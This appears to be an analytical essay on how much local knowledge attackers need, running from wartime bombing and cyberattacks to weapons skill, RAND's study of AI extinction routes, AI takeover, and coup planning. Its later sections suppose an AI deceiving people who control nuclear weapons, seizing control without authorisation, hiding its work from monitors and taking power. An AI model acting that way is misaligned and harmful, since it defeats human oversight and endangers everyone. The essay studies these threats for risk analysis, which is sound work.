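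The oil raids also did damage beyond their main purpose. The same plants supplied much of the nitrogen and methanol that went into explosives, and by the end of the war the Germans were padding their shells with rock salt. The largest synthetic rubber plant stopped because it depended on hydrogen from Leuna. So an attacker may benefit from connections between industries that he does not know about, although his attack may also fail because of stocks and substitutes he does not know about.

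The attack on German aircraft production shows how hard these effects are to trace. Allied bombers hit every known aircraft plant in Germany in early 1944, yet the German air force accepted 39,807 planes that year, compared with 15,596 in 1942. It stopped being a serious threat anyway, mainly because American fighters escorting the bombers were shooting down its planes and killing its experienced pilots. The escorts could do this without anyone knowing how German factories got their parts. The Survey never worked out what had happened to most of the new fighters, even though its staff had the production records and could question the generals. They listed several possibilities, including that some of the planes had never existed.

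Dropping more bombs can also make up for knowing little about the target. The Allies dropped 481,400 tons of bombs on Germany in the second half of 1944, more than three times as much as in the whole of 1943. The bombing knocked out the steel industry, and city raids began to disrupt production, although the Survey could not separate the effect of those raids from everything else that was going wrong by then. Harrison concludes that bombing production had small effects at best, but that bombing transport may have had far-reaching effects once it reached a certain scale. Railways are a good target for an attacker who knows little about an economy, because he can stop coal and bearings from arriving without knowing who needs them.

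### How scattered knowledge helps people recover

Before 1914, many writers thought modern economies would break easily because long supply chains would pass a shock from one industry to the next until everything failed. Harrison quotes the banker Ivan Bloch, who believed in 1899 that a single cruiser loose on one of Britain's trade routes could endanger the country more than a lost battle. During the First World War, German commanders expected their submarines to starve Britain out in weeks. The submarines sank a great deal of shipping, but the British did not go hungry. Prices, government direction of land and labour, and later rationing shifted people's diets from meat and sugar to bread and potatoes.

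Much the same happened in the Second World War. Britain had imported nearly two-thirds of its calories. By 1942, food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first months of the war, yet calories per person had stayed essentially constant, according to VoxEU.

Here the knowledge problem is an advantage to the victims, because after an attack people still have the local knowledge that a planner cannot gather, and they can use it. A farmer knows which meadow will grow potatoes, and a fitter knows which of the scorched lathes will still turn. In Hayek's example of a tin shortage, a can manufacturer would use less tin whether the mine had closed or been bombed. An attacker who wants the damage to last has to anticipate thousands of such people, who have better information than he does.

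But scattered knowledge explains only part of these recoveries. Britain had a rationing system, and Germany had officials who could commandeer workers. Both governments moved resources in bulk, and people on the spot worked out how to use them. Olson also thought that substitution worked best in a rich economy, where every good has many inessential uses, and when the attacker cut off only part of the supply. Japan was less able to adjust. American submarines had largely suppressed its trade with its occupied territories by 1944, and American analysts thought that this blockade alone would have halved Japanese war production by August 1945.

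The people with the knowledge also have to be alive and able to work. The Survey estimated that Allied bombing killed some 300,000 German civilians, well under 1% of the population. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged a fifth of the country's homes, but nearly all its engineers and fitters survived, so German industry kept its tacit knowledge.

### Four computer failures

Attacks on computers allow a cleaner comparison, because investigators can often tell from the code and the logs what the attackers must have known.

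The largest disruption required no knowledge of any victim, since nobody intended it. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes stopped work at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but in many cases someone had to go to each machine and restart it by hand. Some airlines recovered much sooner than Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its system for assigning crews could not catch up. Few people outside Delta could have predicted that. The accident shows how much damage one error can do without any local knowledge, but CrowdStrike's customers had already given it deep access to their machines, which an attacker would first have to gain.

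In June 2017, attackers released a destructive program called NotPetya through accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used for their taxes. The American and British governments identified the attackers as Russian military hackers. Choosing that software took some knowledge of Ukrainian business, but the attackers needed to know nothing about the Danish shipping company Maersk or the American drug maker Merck, which NotPetya also crippled. It even reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. An American official put the total damage at about $10 billion. It is unclear whether the attackers wanted the program to spread so far. Maersk reinstalled 45,000 computers in ten days, and its chairman said the company lost only about 20% of its volume during that time because staff handled cargo by hand. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, the rebuilding relied on a copy of essential data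 in Maersk's Ghana office, which a power cut had disconnected before NotPetya could reach it.

The attack on Ukraine's electricity grid in December 2015 took far more study. The hackers spent at least six months inside the networks of three regional power companies, learning how the control rooms worked. Then they used the companies' own controls to cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, restoring everyone's electricity within about six hours. The hackers may only have wanted to show what they could do. If they wanted a long blackout, they failed because they could not stop crews who knew how to run the substations without the control systems.

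Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, required the most local knowledge of the four. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The United States and Israel probably made it, although neither has admitted it. Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers but did damage only where it found equipment arranged like that at Natanz. Its makers had to know how the plant grouped its centrifuges, how fast they normally turned and what the operators would see on their screens. The *New York Times* reported that Israel had tested the program on centrifuges of the same type. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Stuxnet might have broken about 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 or so centrifuges. Iran replaced them, and its output of enriched uranium kept growing.

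The two broadest disruptions thus took the least local knowledge, while Stuxnet, the most carefully researched attack, broke about a ninth of the machines at one plant. Research is still useful to an attacker who wants to limit damage to a chosen target. Stuxnet's makers wanted to harm the plant at Natanz without harming machines elsewhere, which a program like NotPetya could not have done.

### One program on millions of machines

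NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update caused so much trouble because so many organisations use the same software. Suppose that 1,000 companies each run a program written by their own staff, and an attacker needs 30 days to find a serious flaw in each program. He would need 82 years to find a flaw in every one, but only 30 days if the companies all used the same program.

Standardisation turns a local fact into a general one. A burglar has to visit a building to learn that its lock sticks, but if every building in the country has the same lock, he can buy one and study it at home. In the same way, an attacker who has a copy of a widely used program can look for its flaws without contacting any of the companies that run it. Those companies all depend on one program, as the 20 bakeries all depended on one mill.

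But standard software helps an attacker much less once he has got in. Even if two power companies run identical control programs, he cannot learn from the program which switch serves the hospital. He needs to know that if he wants to cut off the hospital, or to take over the company and keep it running, but not if he just wants to shut down as many computers as possible.

Defenders gain from standardisation too, because one correction can protect everyone who installs it. In November 2026, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He credited AI with making flaws quicker to find and fix. Still, each organisation has to know where it runs the old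 version, and an attacker may find a server that the organisation has forgotten about.

### AI and the cost of finding things out

AI has made such forgotten details easier to find. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Its analysts said the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run, so they can take minutes to find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

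These are local facts, and sometimes nobody in the victim's own organisation remembers them. Hayek's planner could not have everything in the country inspected every day. An attacker with cheap agents can come close to that, at least for whatever an organisation has connected to the internet. The knowledge problem therefore gives less protection to facts stored on a computer, but as much as before to facts that people carry only in their heads.

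The NCSC also found that current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warned that later ones might not be. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A week later, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, although nobody had planted a flaw in it for them to find.

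### Five months of preparation for a four-minute theft

Stealing from a particular company still takes patience. On October 29, 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) gives the company's account of how they did it.

The preparation began in June. An employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets, which store and trade its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned what he did and who worked with him. That information mattered because only a limited number of engineers had direct access to the wallets. In September, another engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fake company, met its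 supposed chief executive by video, and then downloaded malicious code. On October 20, the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines. Nine days later, they emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes and went on to others.

Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, reported no sign that any of the wallets' secret keys had leaked. The hackers had instead found out which people could open the wallets. Collecting and using this local knowledge took them almost five months. A thief needs such knowledge more than a vandal does, because he wants the money to arrive somewhere he controls.

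Binance was slow to react even though it had the knowledge in-house. During the theft, it had to invent procedures for cancelling the hackers' permissions, and the last unauthorised transfer went through nearly four hours after the first. It still froze about $2.85 billion. The internal AI tool's role is also relevant to Timothy Lee's concession about putting AI in charge of everything, since a system already working inside a company may have access that took these outsiders months to get.

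### A weakness in the mathematics

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that tests of their unreleased AI models had turned up flaws in cryptography now in use on the internet. Each company made its discovery independently of the other. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods that rely on it. The companies did not say which encryption methods the weaknesses affect. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics.

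A theorem about a cipher is an especially pure case of general knowledge, because it is true in every bank and ministry that uses the cipher and can be discovered without contacts inside any of them. Two companies reached such results independently, so others probably can as well. A serious enough weakness could also give an attacker a great deal of local knowledge, since decrypted messages can reveal who holds which password and which officer distrusts his commander. The attacker would still have to intercept the messages and work out which of them mattered.

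Repairing the weakness, by contrast, is local work, because each organisation has to find every place it uses the old methods and replace them without breaking anything that depends on them. Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the problem before almost anyone else, and had planned to finish moving their own systems off the old methods several years from now. They have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems to be ready sooner.

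## Killing on a world scale: weapons know-how and the last survivors

The Hiroshima bomb showed that someone with a powerful enough weapon can kill the people of a city without knowing how the city works. Some of the worst mass deaths in history took even less knowledge, because nobody planned them. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of research on what could kill everyone, cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. The colonists knew little about most of these peoples, and no one at the time knew what caused the diseases.

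There are two main objections to the claim that an AI could kill everyone while knowing so little. The first is that making weapons takes tacit skill, which nobody can learn from a textbook. The second is that killing everyone requires reaching everyone, including people the attacker has never heard of.

### The skill of making weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the world could partly uninvent the atomic bomb. The physics would stay in the textbooks, but if the designers stopped working and trained no successors, anyone who wanted a bomb later would have to reinvent much of it.

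The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) recounts some of the history behind this claim. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, expected the design to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too simple, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. In June 1945, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. With Stalin's full support, Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain took longer still, although several British scientists had worked on the original.

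Missing skill does not explain all of these delays, since the Soviet Union also had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war. A failure inside the United States is better evidence. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Michael Aaron Dennis in a CIA journal, describes what happened after the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952. Its designers were able people with access to everything that Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed, and one didn't even bring down the tower that held the device. The designers had made the task harder by trying new ideas, but their ability and the right documents were still not enough at first.

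Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but it makes early failures more likely and adds cost and time. He reports that an excellent astrophysicist needs about ten years to become a good weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. MacKenzie and Spinardi allow that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. The skill barrier therefore helps mainly by delaying a programme, which gives others time to notice it. American intelligence, for example, followed South Africa's nuclear programme in reasonable detail, even though it was small and secret.

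Biological weapons may depend even more on skill, because living organisms change and react to how people handle them. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied past programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that gathering the necessary information and experts did not guarantee success. Her 2014 book of the same name also covers Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. As Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) recount in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, the book describes how both superpowers suffered delays and repeated failures when they tried to move work between sites or teams.

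The Soviet programme had more money than the American one and a government that could order people to work on it. But Nolan (2016) explains in *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, a review of the book, that secrecy got in its way. Scientists had little chance to talk to colleagues, even within their own laboratories. Political overseers reported on them, and some scientists falsified results or carried out orders they knew would fail. They did better when the government let them communicate more freely. Even so, by a defector's account, the programme produced hundreds of tons of biological agents.

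The rules that keep a weapons programme secret from outsiders also prevent its own staff, who each know part of the answer, from putting the parts together. An AI that did the work with many copies of itself might avoid this problem, because the copies could share what they learned with each other without telling anyone else. They would still need laboratories, and either robots or people to work in them.

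Aum Shinrikyo had money and university-trained scientists, and according to ÓhÉigeartaigh it wanted to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. It tried to make a biological weapon and failed. Its nerve-agent attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed about twenty people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes part of the failure to tacit knowledge the cult lost when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. Aum fell far short of its goal, though it is only one group, and a more competent one might do better.

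### Whether AI removes the skill barrier

By early 2025, AI models had become very good at answering questions about laboratory work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. That summer, researchers tested whether such answers would help beginners in the laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet, and gave them eight weeks to do laboratory tasks like those virologists perform. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the AI group completed the central series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

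Those percentages represent about four people versus five, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also doesn't show that a lack of tacit skill held the novices back. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. They also found that models from 2026 advise more accurately, so a repeat of the trial might turn out differently. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that professional scientists also get less help from AI in the laboratory than elsewhere.

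Experts disagree about how long such barriers last. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in a 2024 podcast that new technologies, including AI, do not overcome the skill barrier, because new tools require new expertise (George Mason University, 2024). Dennis gives an opposing example. When biologists first adopted a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Both may be right, since a machine can take over one technique while combining many techniques still takes experience.

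But even a lasting skill barrier would do little to support the argument from Hayek. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls tacit knowledge local because it belongs to particular people in particular laboratories. They know how their own equipment and materials behave, and they don't need to know how Lagos gets its food. An AI with its own laboratory could learn the same things by trial and error or hire people who already know them. It would have to overcome a shortage of skill and avoid discovery, but it would not have to gather the scattered knowledge on which a society runs.

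### Weapons that already exist

An attacker who takes existing weapons doesn't need most of the skill required to make them. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the world's stock of nuclear warheads at about 12,500, nearly 90% of them American or Russian. He cites one team's estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a nuclear war between those two countries, because smoke from burning cities and industrial sites would block sunlight for years and crops would fail. Another team expects much less soot and milder effects. If the higher estimate is right, whoever started the war could cause these deaths without knowing where anyone's food came from, because the smoke would darken farms everywhere.

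Getting control of the warheads is a separate problem. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three ways in which researchers at RAND, an American research institute, thought AI might cause nuclear weapons to be used. A government might deliberately give AI a role in its nuclear decisions. An AI might deceive the people with authority to launch. Or, if safeguards had weakened, it might gain control without authorisation.

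Deceiving the people who control a weapon would take a good deal of local knowledge, such as whom they trust and what warnings they would believe. Breaking in would take local knowledge of the safeguards, which governments try to keep secret. An AI that already had a role in the chain of command would need much less, since its employers would have taught it the procedures. So seizing a weapon doesn't require the tacit skill of making one, but it does require local knowledge about its owners, unless they hand over access.

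Dennis calls nuclear weapons fragile objects that need an elaborate support system costing millions or even billions of dollars a year. An attacker who means to use the weapons at once can ignore that upkeep, but keeping them as a standing threat requires the technicians to go on doing their jobs.

### Counting the survivors

An attack that killed billions of people could still leave survivors. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, starts from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The researchers tried to disprove it, examining whether an AI could kill everyone rather than whether it would want to. They expected an AI to fail because humans are so numerous, widely dispersed and adaptable. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, described the work for a general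 audience in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

If a catastrophe kills a fraction d of the world's 8.2 billion people, the number of survivors is 8.2 billion × (1 − d).

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999% | 820 |

Even the top row would be the worst disaster in history, but it would leave about as many people as were alive in the mid-1700s. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors, an attacker would have to kill all but about one person in two million.

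Raising the death toll from 90% to 99% of the world's population means killing another 738 million people. Going from 99.99% to 99.9999% means killing only about 812,000 more, but they have survived everything so far.

The survivors' chances also depend on why they survived. A disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% would leave about 100 people in a city of a million, most of whom would have lost everyone they knew. A disease that killed everyone it infected but missed one person in 10,000 would leave the same 820,000 people worldwide, but many would live in intact communities that had cut themselves off, with their own farmers and midwives. These communities would have a much better chance of carrying on.

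Suppose those 820,000 people live in 1,000 groups of 820. An attacker who finds and kills 99% of the groups misses about ten of them, which contain 8,200 people. Their locations are local knowledge, which goes out of date whenever a group moves. Searching repeatedly can make up for some of the attacker's ignorance. Three searches that each find 90% of the remaining groups would leave only one group. But groups that escape the first search are probably better hidden than the others, so later searches are likely to find a smaller share.

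Other species offer some evidence that disease rarely kills the last survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a study which found that infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. That figure covers natural diseases, not ones designed to kill, so it would be a poor guide to a deliberate attack.

### RAND's three routes

RAND's researchers looked at nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

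They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or contaminate all the world's farmland. Vermeer adds that even explosions over the places with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. He expects some people would survive the resulting nuclear winter.

They were less sure about pathogens. According to The Sociable, they reported that they could not determine whether this route was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out. Vermeer thinks lethality close to 100% is probably achievable. He sees the main limit as communities isolating themselves once they saw what was happening, which would force the AI to find and kill them some other way. Other researchers' estimates vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites two researchers who call the chance of extinction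 from a biological weapon extremely low, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk at 1 in 30 over the next century.

The climate route came closest to disproving the researchers' hypothesis. Some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave no habitable place on Earth. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. The report describes the use of the stronger gases as "a true extinction threat", though the researchers were unclear about what AI would contribute to it.

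Heating the planet is the only one of the three routes that wouldn't require the attacker to find people, because everyone on Earth depends on one atmosphere, as the 20 bakeries depended on one mill. But he would have to organise chemical production on an industrial scale and hide it from international monitors for as long as it took. He would also have to manage the factories' suppliers, breakdowns and suspicious employees. This route therefore requires a great deal of knowledge about production, though very little about the victims.

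Across all three routes, the researchers concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and do not detect it
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers

Vermeer writes that an AI that didn't meet every one of these requirements would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one that met them all, perhaps without meaning to. Controlling physical systems and deceiving people both take local knowledge, because plants and the people who run them differ. The AI would also have to run without human help, the last requirement, because most of the killing would be over before it reached the isolated groups, and by then there might be nobody left to keep its power on.

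The researchers mostly considered each route separately, but they acknowledged that a capable attacker would probably combine several, so each would have to achieve less. They also noted that a small surviving population could later die out in a natural disaster that a larger one would withstand. An attacker might therefore cause extinction without finding the last survivors, but could not count on it.

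### Killing after taking control

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to draw public attention to such dangers, made two criticisms of RAND's study. In one, it said it saw no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND considered. That is a fair objection to any claim that extinction is impossible, although it does not identify another method that would work.

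Its other criticism was that RAND had left out the easier route to extinction, in which an AI takes power first. People who take power by force rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. After a takeover, an AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, so it wouldn't have to reach everyone before they scattered.

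The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. By its figures, the raid killed 1,150 people and a country of 9 million surrendered, which is one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. These deaths alone may not explain the surrender, because German troops were already fighting in the city and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next. The raids on London and Hamburg killed many more people without forcing a surrender. Still, the example supports the point that conquerors need to kill only a small part of a population when the rest believe they have lost.

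The German occupation of the Netherlands tests the claim that control makes killing easy. The occupiers could use Dutch officials and an unusually complete population register, which listed who was Jewish and where they lived. The Germans would have struggled to collect that information before the occupation, but as rulers they could demand it. They murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. Thousands still survived in hiding, despite the register and years of searching, because people who knew where they were refused to cooperate.

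An AI might have much more time than the Germans had, and much better surveillance. It could search repeatedly, and people born under its rule might have nowhere to hide. The Observatory's reply therefore resolves much of the difficulty RAND found, but only if the AI has already taken power and can keep it. Taking and keeping power requires a different kind of knowledge, about whom people obey and why.

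### From mass death to collapse to extinction

An AI that only wanted to stop humans from resisting would not need to hunt down the last of them. A few hundred thousand scattered survivors could not run an air force or a chip factory, so they would not threaten an AI that could maintain itself. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people who warn of "doom" from AI include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, as well as extinction.

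Rare skills would disappear long before people did. If a catastrophe killed at random, a trade with 10,000 practitioners worldwide would have about 100 left after 99% of humanity died, and about one after 99.99% died. That last practitioner may never meet anyone he could teach. For a group as small as the 50 experienced weapons designers that Dennis mentions, a catastrophe that killed 99% of people would have about a 60% chance of killing them all. An attacker who killed on this scale would destroy rare skills without having to know which ones a civilisation depends on.

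Nobody knows how many deaths would cause an irreversible collapse. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and kingdoms and towns carried on. But most Europeans then were farmers, whose skills were common in every village. A modern economy relies much more on rare skills, though it also has books, machines and a far larger population to help it recover.

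An attacker could also try to cause collapse by disabling electricity, transport and communications instead of killing people directly. Many people would then die of hunger and disease, but the survivors would find substitutes and make repairs, as the Germans did after the bombing of Schweinfurt. An AI attacker that still depended on human power stations would also have to avoid cutting off its own electricity.

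An attacker therefore needs more knowledge the more complete the destruction he wants. To kill a large part of humanity, he needs general knowledge of how a weapon works, and either the tacit skill to make it or enough local knowledge to take it from its owners, but he can know almost nothing about his victims' lives. To cause a lasting collapse, he has to either kill so many people that the survivors lack the skills to rebuild, or know enough about how people would repair or replace what he destroys to prevent them from doing so. To cause extinction, he also has to find the last few thousand people, who may be hiding from him, or make the whole planet uninhabitable. He has to be able to continue after the society around him has stopped working.

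## Seizing a state and keeping people obedient

Anyone who wants to rule people rather than kill them has to get them to obey. Conquerors have mostly done this by defeating the existing government's army. Plotters inside a country can do it with far fewer people by taking over a government that millions already obey.

### A small part of the state

Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (2016), the revised edition of his 1968 handbook, defines a coup as the infiltration of a small but critical part of the state, which the plotters then use to cut the government off from the rest. The plotters have no crowds or army of their own, so, Luttwak writes, "the power will come from the state itself."

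His figures for Portugal in 1967 show how small that part can be. The armed forces had about 150,000 members, but most were in Africa, and many of those at home lacked transport or training. Luttwak counted only three or four battalions, perhaps 4,000 people, that could have intervened effectively in Lisbon. The other 97% hardly mattered, because by the time they arrived, either the coup would have failed or the plotters would be the government and giving them orders.

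The plotters do not have to win over all 4,000 either. They need a few units to act for them and the others to stay out of it for a day or so. Much of a coup therefore consists of disabling units, which can require the help of very few people. In one of Luttwak's invented examples, a force of 3,000 men is stationed 300 kilometres from the capital and would have to come by air. The pilots could stop them by refusing to fly, and the radio operators, the airport guards or the control-tower staff could each stop them too. Luttwak estimates that such a force might become useless for this task if 1% of its men stopped cooperating. A simpler force that lost 10% of its people would be only about 10% less effective. The complicated force is more vulnerable because, like the production line with 100 dials, it depends on many steps that must all work.

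### What plotters have to find out

According to Luttwak, plotters need to know:

- which units could reach the capital before the new government is in control, usually within 12 to 24 hours
- which level of command in each unit really gives the orders
- who the leaders are at that level
- which technicians the unit cannot operate without
- how these people feel about the government, and whether the leaders' men would follow them

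An organisation chart will not show most of this. In some armies, divisional commanders hold high rank, but headquarters sends its orders straight to the battalions. Recruiting one of these commanders gains a plotter nothing, because battalion officers will probably query or report any order the commander gives them.

Officers' loyalties are the hardest thing to learn. Luttwak thinks outsiders can easily learn an officer's ethnic group and, with more trouble, his politics, but that only his family and closest friends know whether he resents his superiors enough to want them gone. Plotters can make a rough guess about who is resentful from published promotions. In Luttwak's example, a class of 130 cadets has produced two brigadiers, 18 colonels, 33 majors and 55 captains, while seven are still lieutenants. The captains and majors may like the regime less than the colonels do. The lieutenants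 probably resent it most, but some may have stayed lieutenants because they are incompetent.

Plotters can't check their guesses safely, because an officer invited to join a coup has good reason to report it. The invitation may be a trap set by the security service. If it is genuine, he can get a certain reward now by reporting it or an uncertain one later by joining. Luttwak's examples involve 15 to 45 leaders per battalion. If each approach carried an independent 5% risk of being reported, 15 approaches would all stay secret 46% of the time, and 45 approaches only 10% of the time. For 45 approaches to have an even chance of staying secret, the risk would have to be about 1.5% each. This is an O-ring problem, in which one failure can ruin the whole effort, so plotters have to know the people they approach well.

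Plotters cannot learn any of this from a handbook. In August 1972, Moroccan fighter jets fired on the airliner carrying King Hassan II, reportedly on the orders of his defence minister, Mohammad Oufkir. The king landed safely and loyal troops protected him. Luttwak reports that searchers later found a heavily annotated French copy of his coup handbook on the dead minister's desk. Oufkir had studied the general principles and the attack still failed, but bad aim was partly to blame, so the case is only weak evidence that plotters need local knowledge.

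Rulers who fear coups try to make the local knowledge harder to get. They keep several armed forces that can fight each other, and forbid their officers to mix. Luttwak writes that even a birthday party may lead to interrogations if officers from the army, the national guard and the gendarmerie all attend. These rulers also have several spy services watch the soldiers and each other. Syria had five such services before its civil war, and Yasser Arafat had about twelve. In 1977 South Korea instead merged three military security agencies to improve coordination against the North. Two years later, after the president's assassination, the head of the merged agency used it to seize power.

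These precautions weaken a country's armed forces, because measures that stop units from plotting together also make it harder for them to fight together. *Coup-proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) examines this effect, and Luttwak blames the precautions for several Arab defeats.

### What soldiers expect other soldiers to do

Even if plotters knew every officer's opinion, they might not be able to predict who will win. Singh argues in *Seizing power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to end up on the same side as other soldiers. He rejects the simpler ideas that a coup is a small battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election, in which soldiers back whoever they prefer. Officers usually want to avoid a civil war inside their own army, and, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes, choosing the losing side is extremely dangerous for them.

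Game theorists call this a coordination game, meaning that each player's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a battalion commander suffers a loss of 10 if he ends up on the losing side, and a loss of 2 from betraying the government, whoever wins. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, his average losses are:

- joining: 10(1 − p) + 2
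- staying loyal: 10p

He loses less by joining the coup whenever p, its chance of success, is above 0.6. So even though he dislikes the coup, he will join if he thinks it has a 70% chance of succeeding.

If ten commanders all reason like this, the coup fails when each expects the others to stay loyal and succeeds when each expects them to join, though their opinions of the government are the same in both cases.

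Plotters should therefore try to make their victory look certain before it is. A broadcast can do this because every commander who hears it also knows that the others are hearing it. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this part of the theory to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, which people have when everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The same words sent secretly to each commander could have much less effect.

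Singh based his account on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He also studied ten coups in Ghana in detail, grouping them by the rank of the people who started them. Worldwide, coups by top commanders succeeded about two-thirds of the time, compared with about 40% for middle-ranking officers and under 30% for the lower ranks. Singh attributes the difference to what each group can do to shape expectations. Generals can call a meeting and announce the change as settled. Majors and colonels have to move their own units and also persuade others. Sergeants and privates can do little except seize a radio station and try to make a convincing broadcast.

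A general also commands more soldiers than a sergeant, so the ranking alone would fit the idea of a coup as a battle. Singh's main evidence for his own theory is that plotters who appeared to be in control usually won. This is hard to interpret, because plotters who are already winning can more easily appear to be in control. The Ghanaian interviews help because participants described what they believed while the outcome was still undecided. Lieutenant Samuel Arthur came close to overthrowing Ghana's government in 1967 with only about 120 men, which would be hard to explain if the number of soldiers decided the outcome.

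If Singh is right, plotters can replace some local knowledge with a good bluff. They do not have to know each commander's private opinion if they can make all the commanders expect the same outcome. But they do have to know what would convince the commanders, such as whose voice they would recognise, and they have to silence anyone who could contradict the bluff.

### How often coups succeed

About half of coup attempts succeed. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, found 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They counted an attempt when soldiers or other members of the state elite openly and illegally tried to remove the chief executive, and a success when the perpetrators held power for at least seven days. *Coups and regimes*, using a later version of the data, gives 245 successes in 491 attempts. Rates vary widely between countries, from nine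 successes out of 13 in Haiti to none out of 13 in Venezuela.

The figure of one-half covers only plotters who got as far as an open attempt, so it does not mean that someone starting a plot has an even chance. Powell and Thyne left out plots and rumours that never led to an open attempt, partly because governments often invent them. A real conspiracy that an informer exposed in its second week would therefore not appear in their data. Nobody knows how many of those there have been, but they are the cases in which plotters misjudged someone's loyalty earliest.

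### Petrograd, Moscow and Turkey

The Bolsheviks took Petrograd, then the Russian capital, on October 25, 1917, by the calendar Russia then used. Historians disagree about whether to call it a coup or a revolution, but the seizure of the city resembled Luttwak's description. The Bolsheviks held no government posts, but they had a majority in the Petrograd Soviet, a council of workers' and soldiers' delegates. In March, the Soviet had told soldiers to ignore military orders from the new authorities that conflicted with its own. Although the government formally commanded the garrison, the Soviet was close to controlling it in practice.

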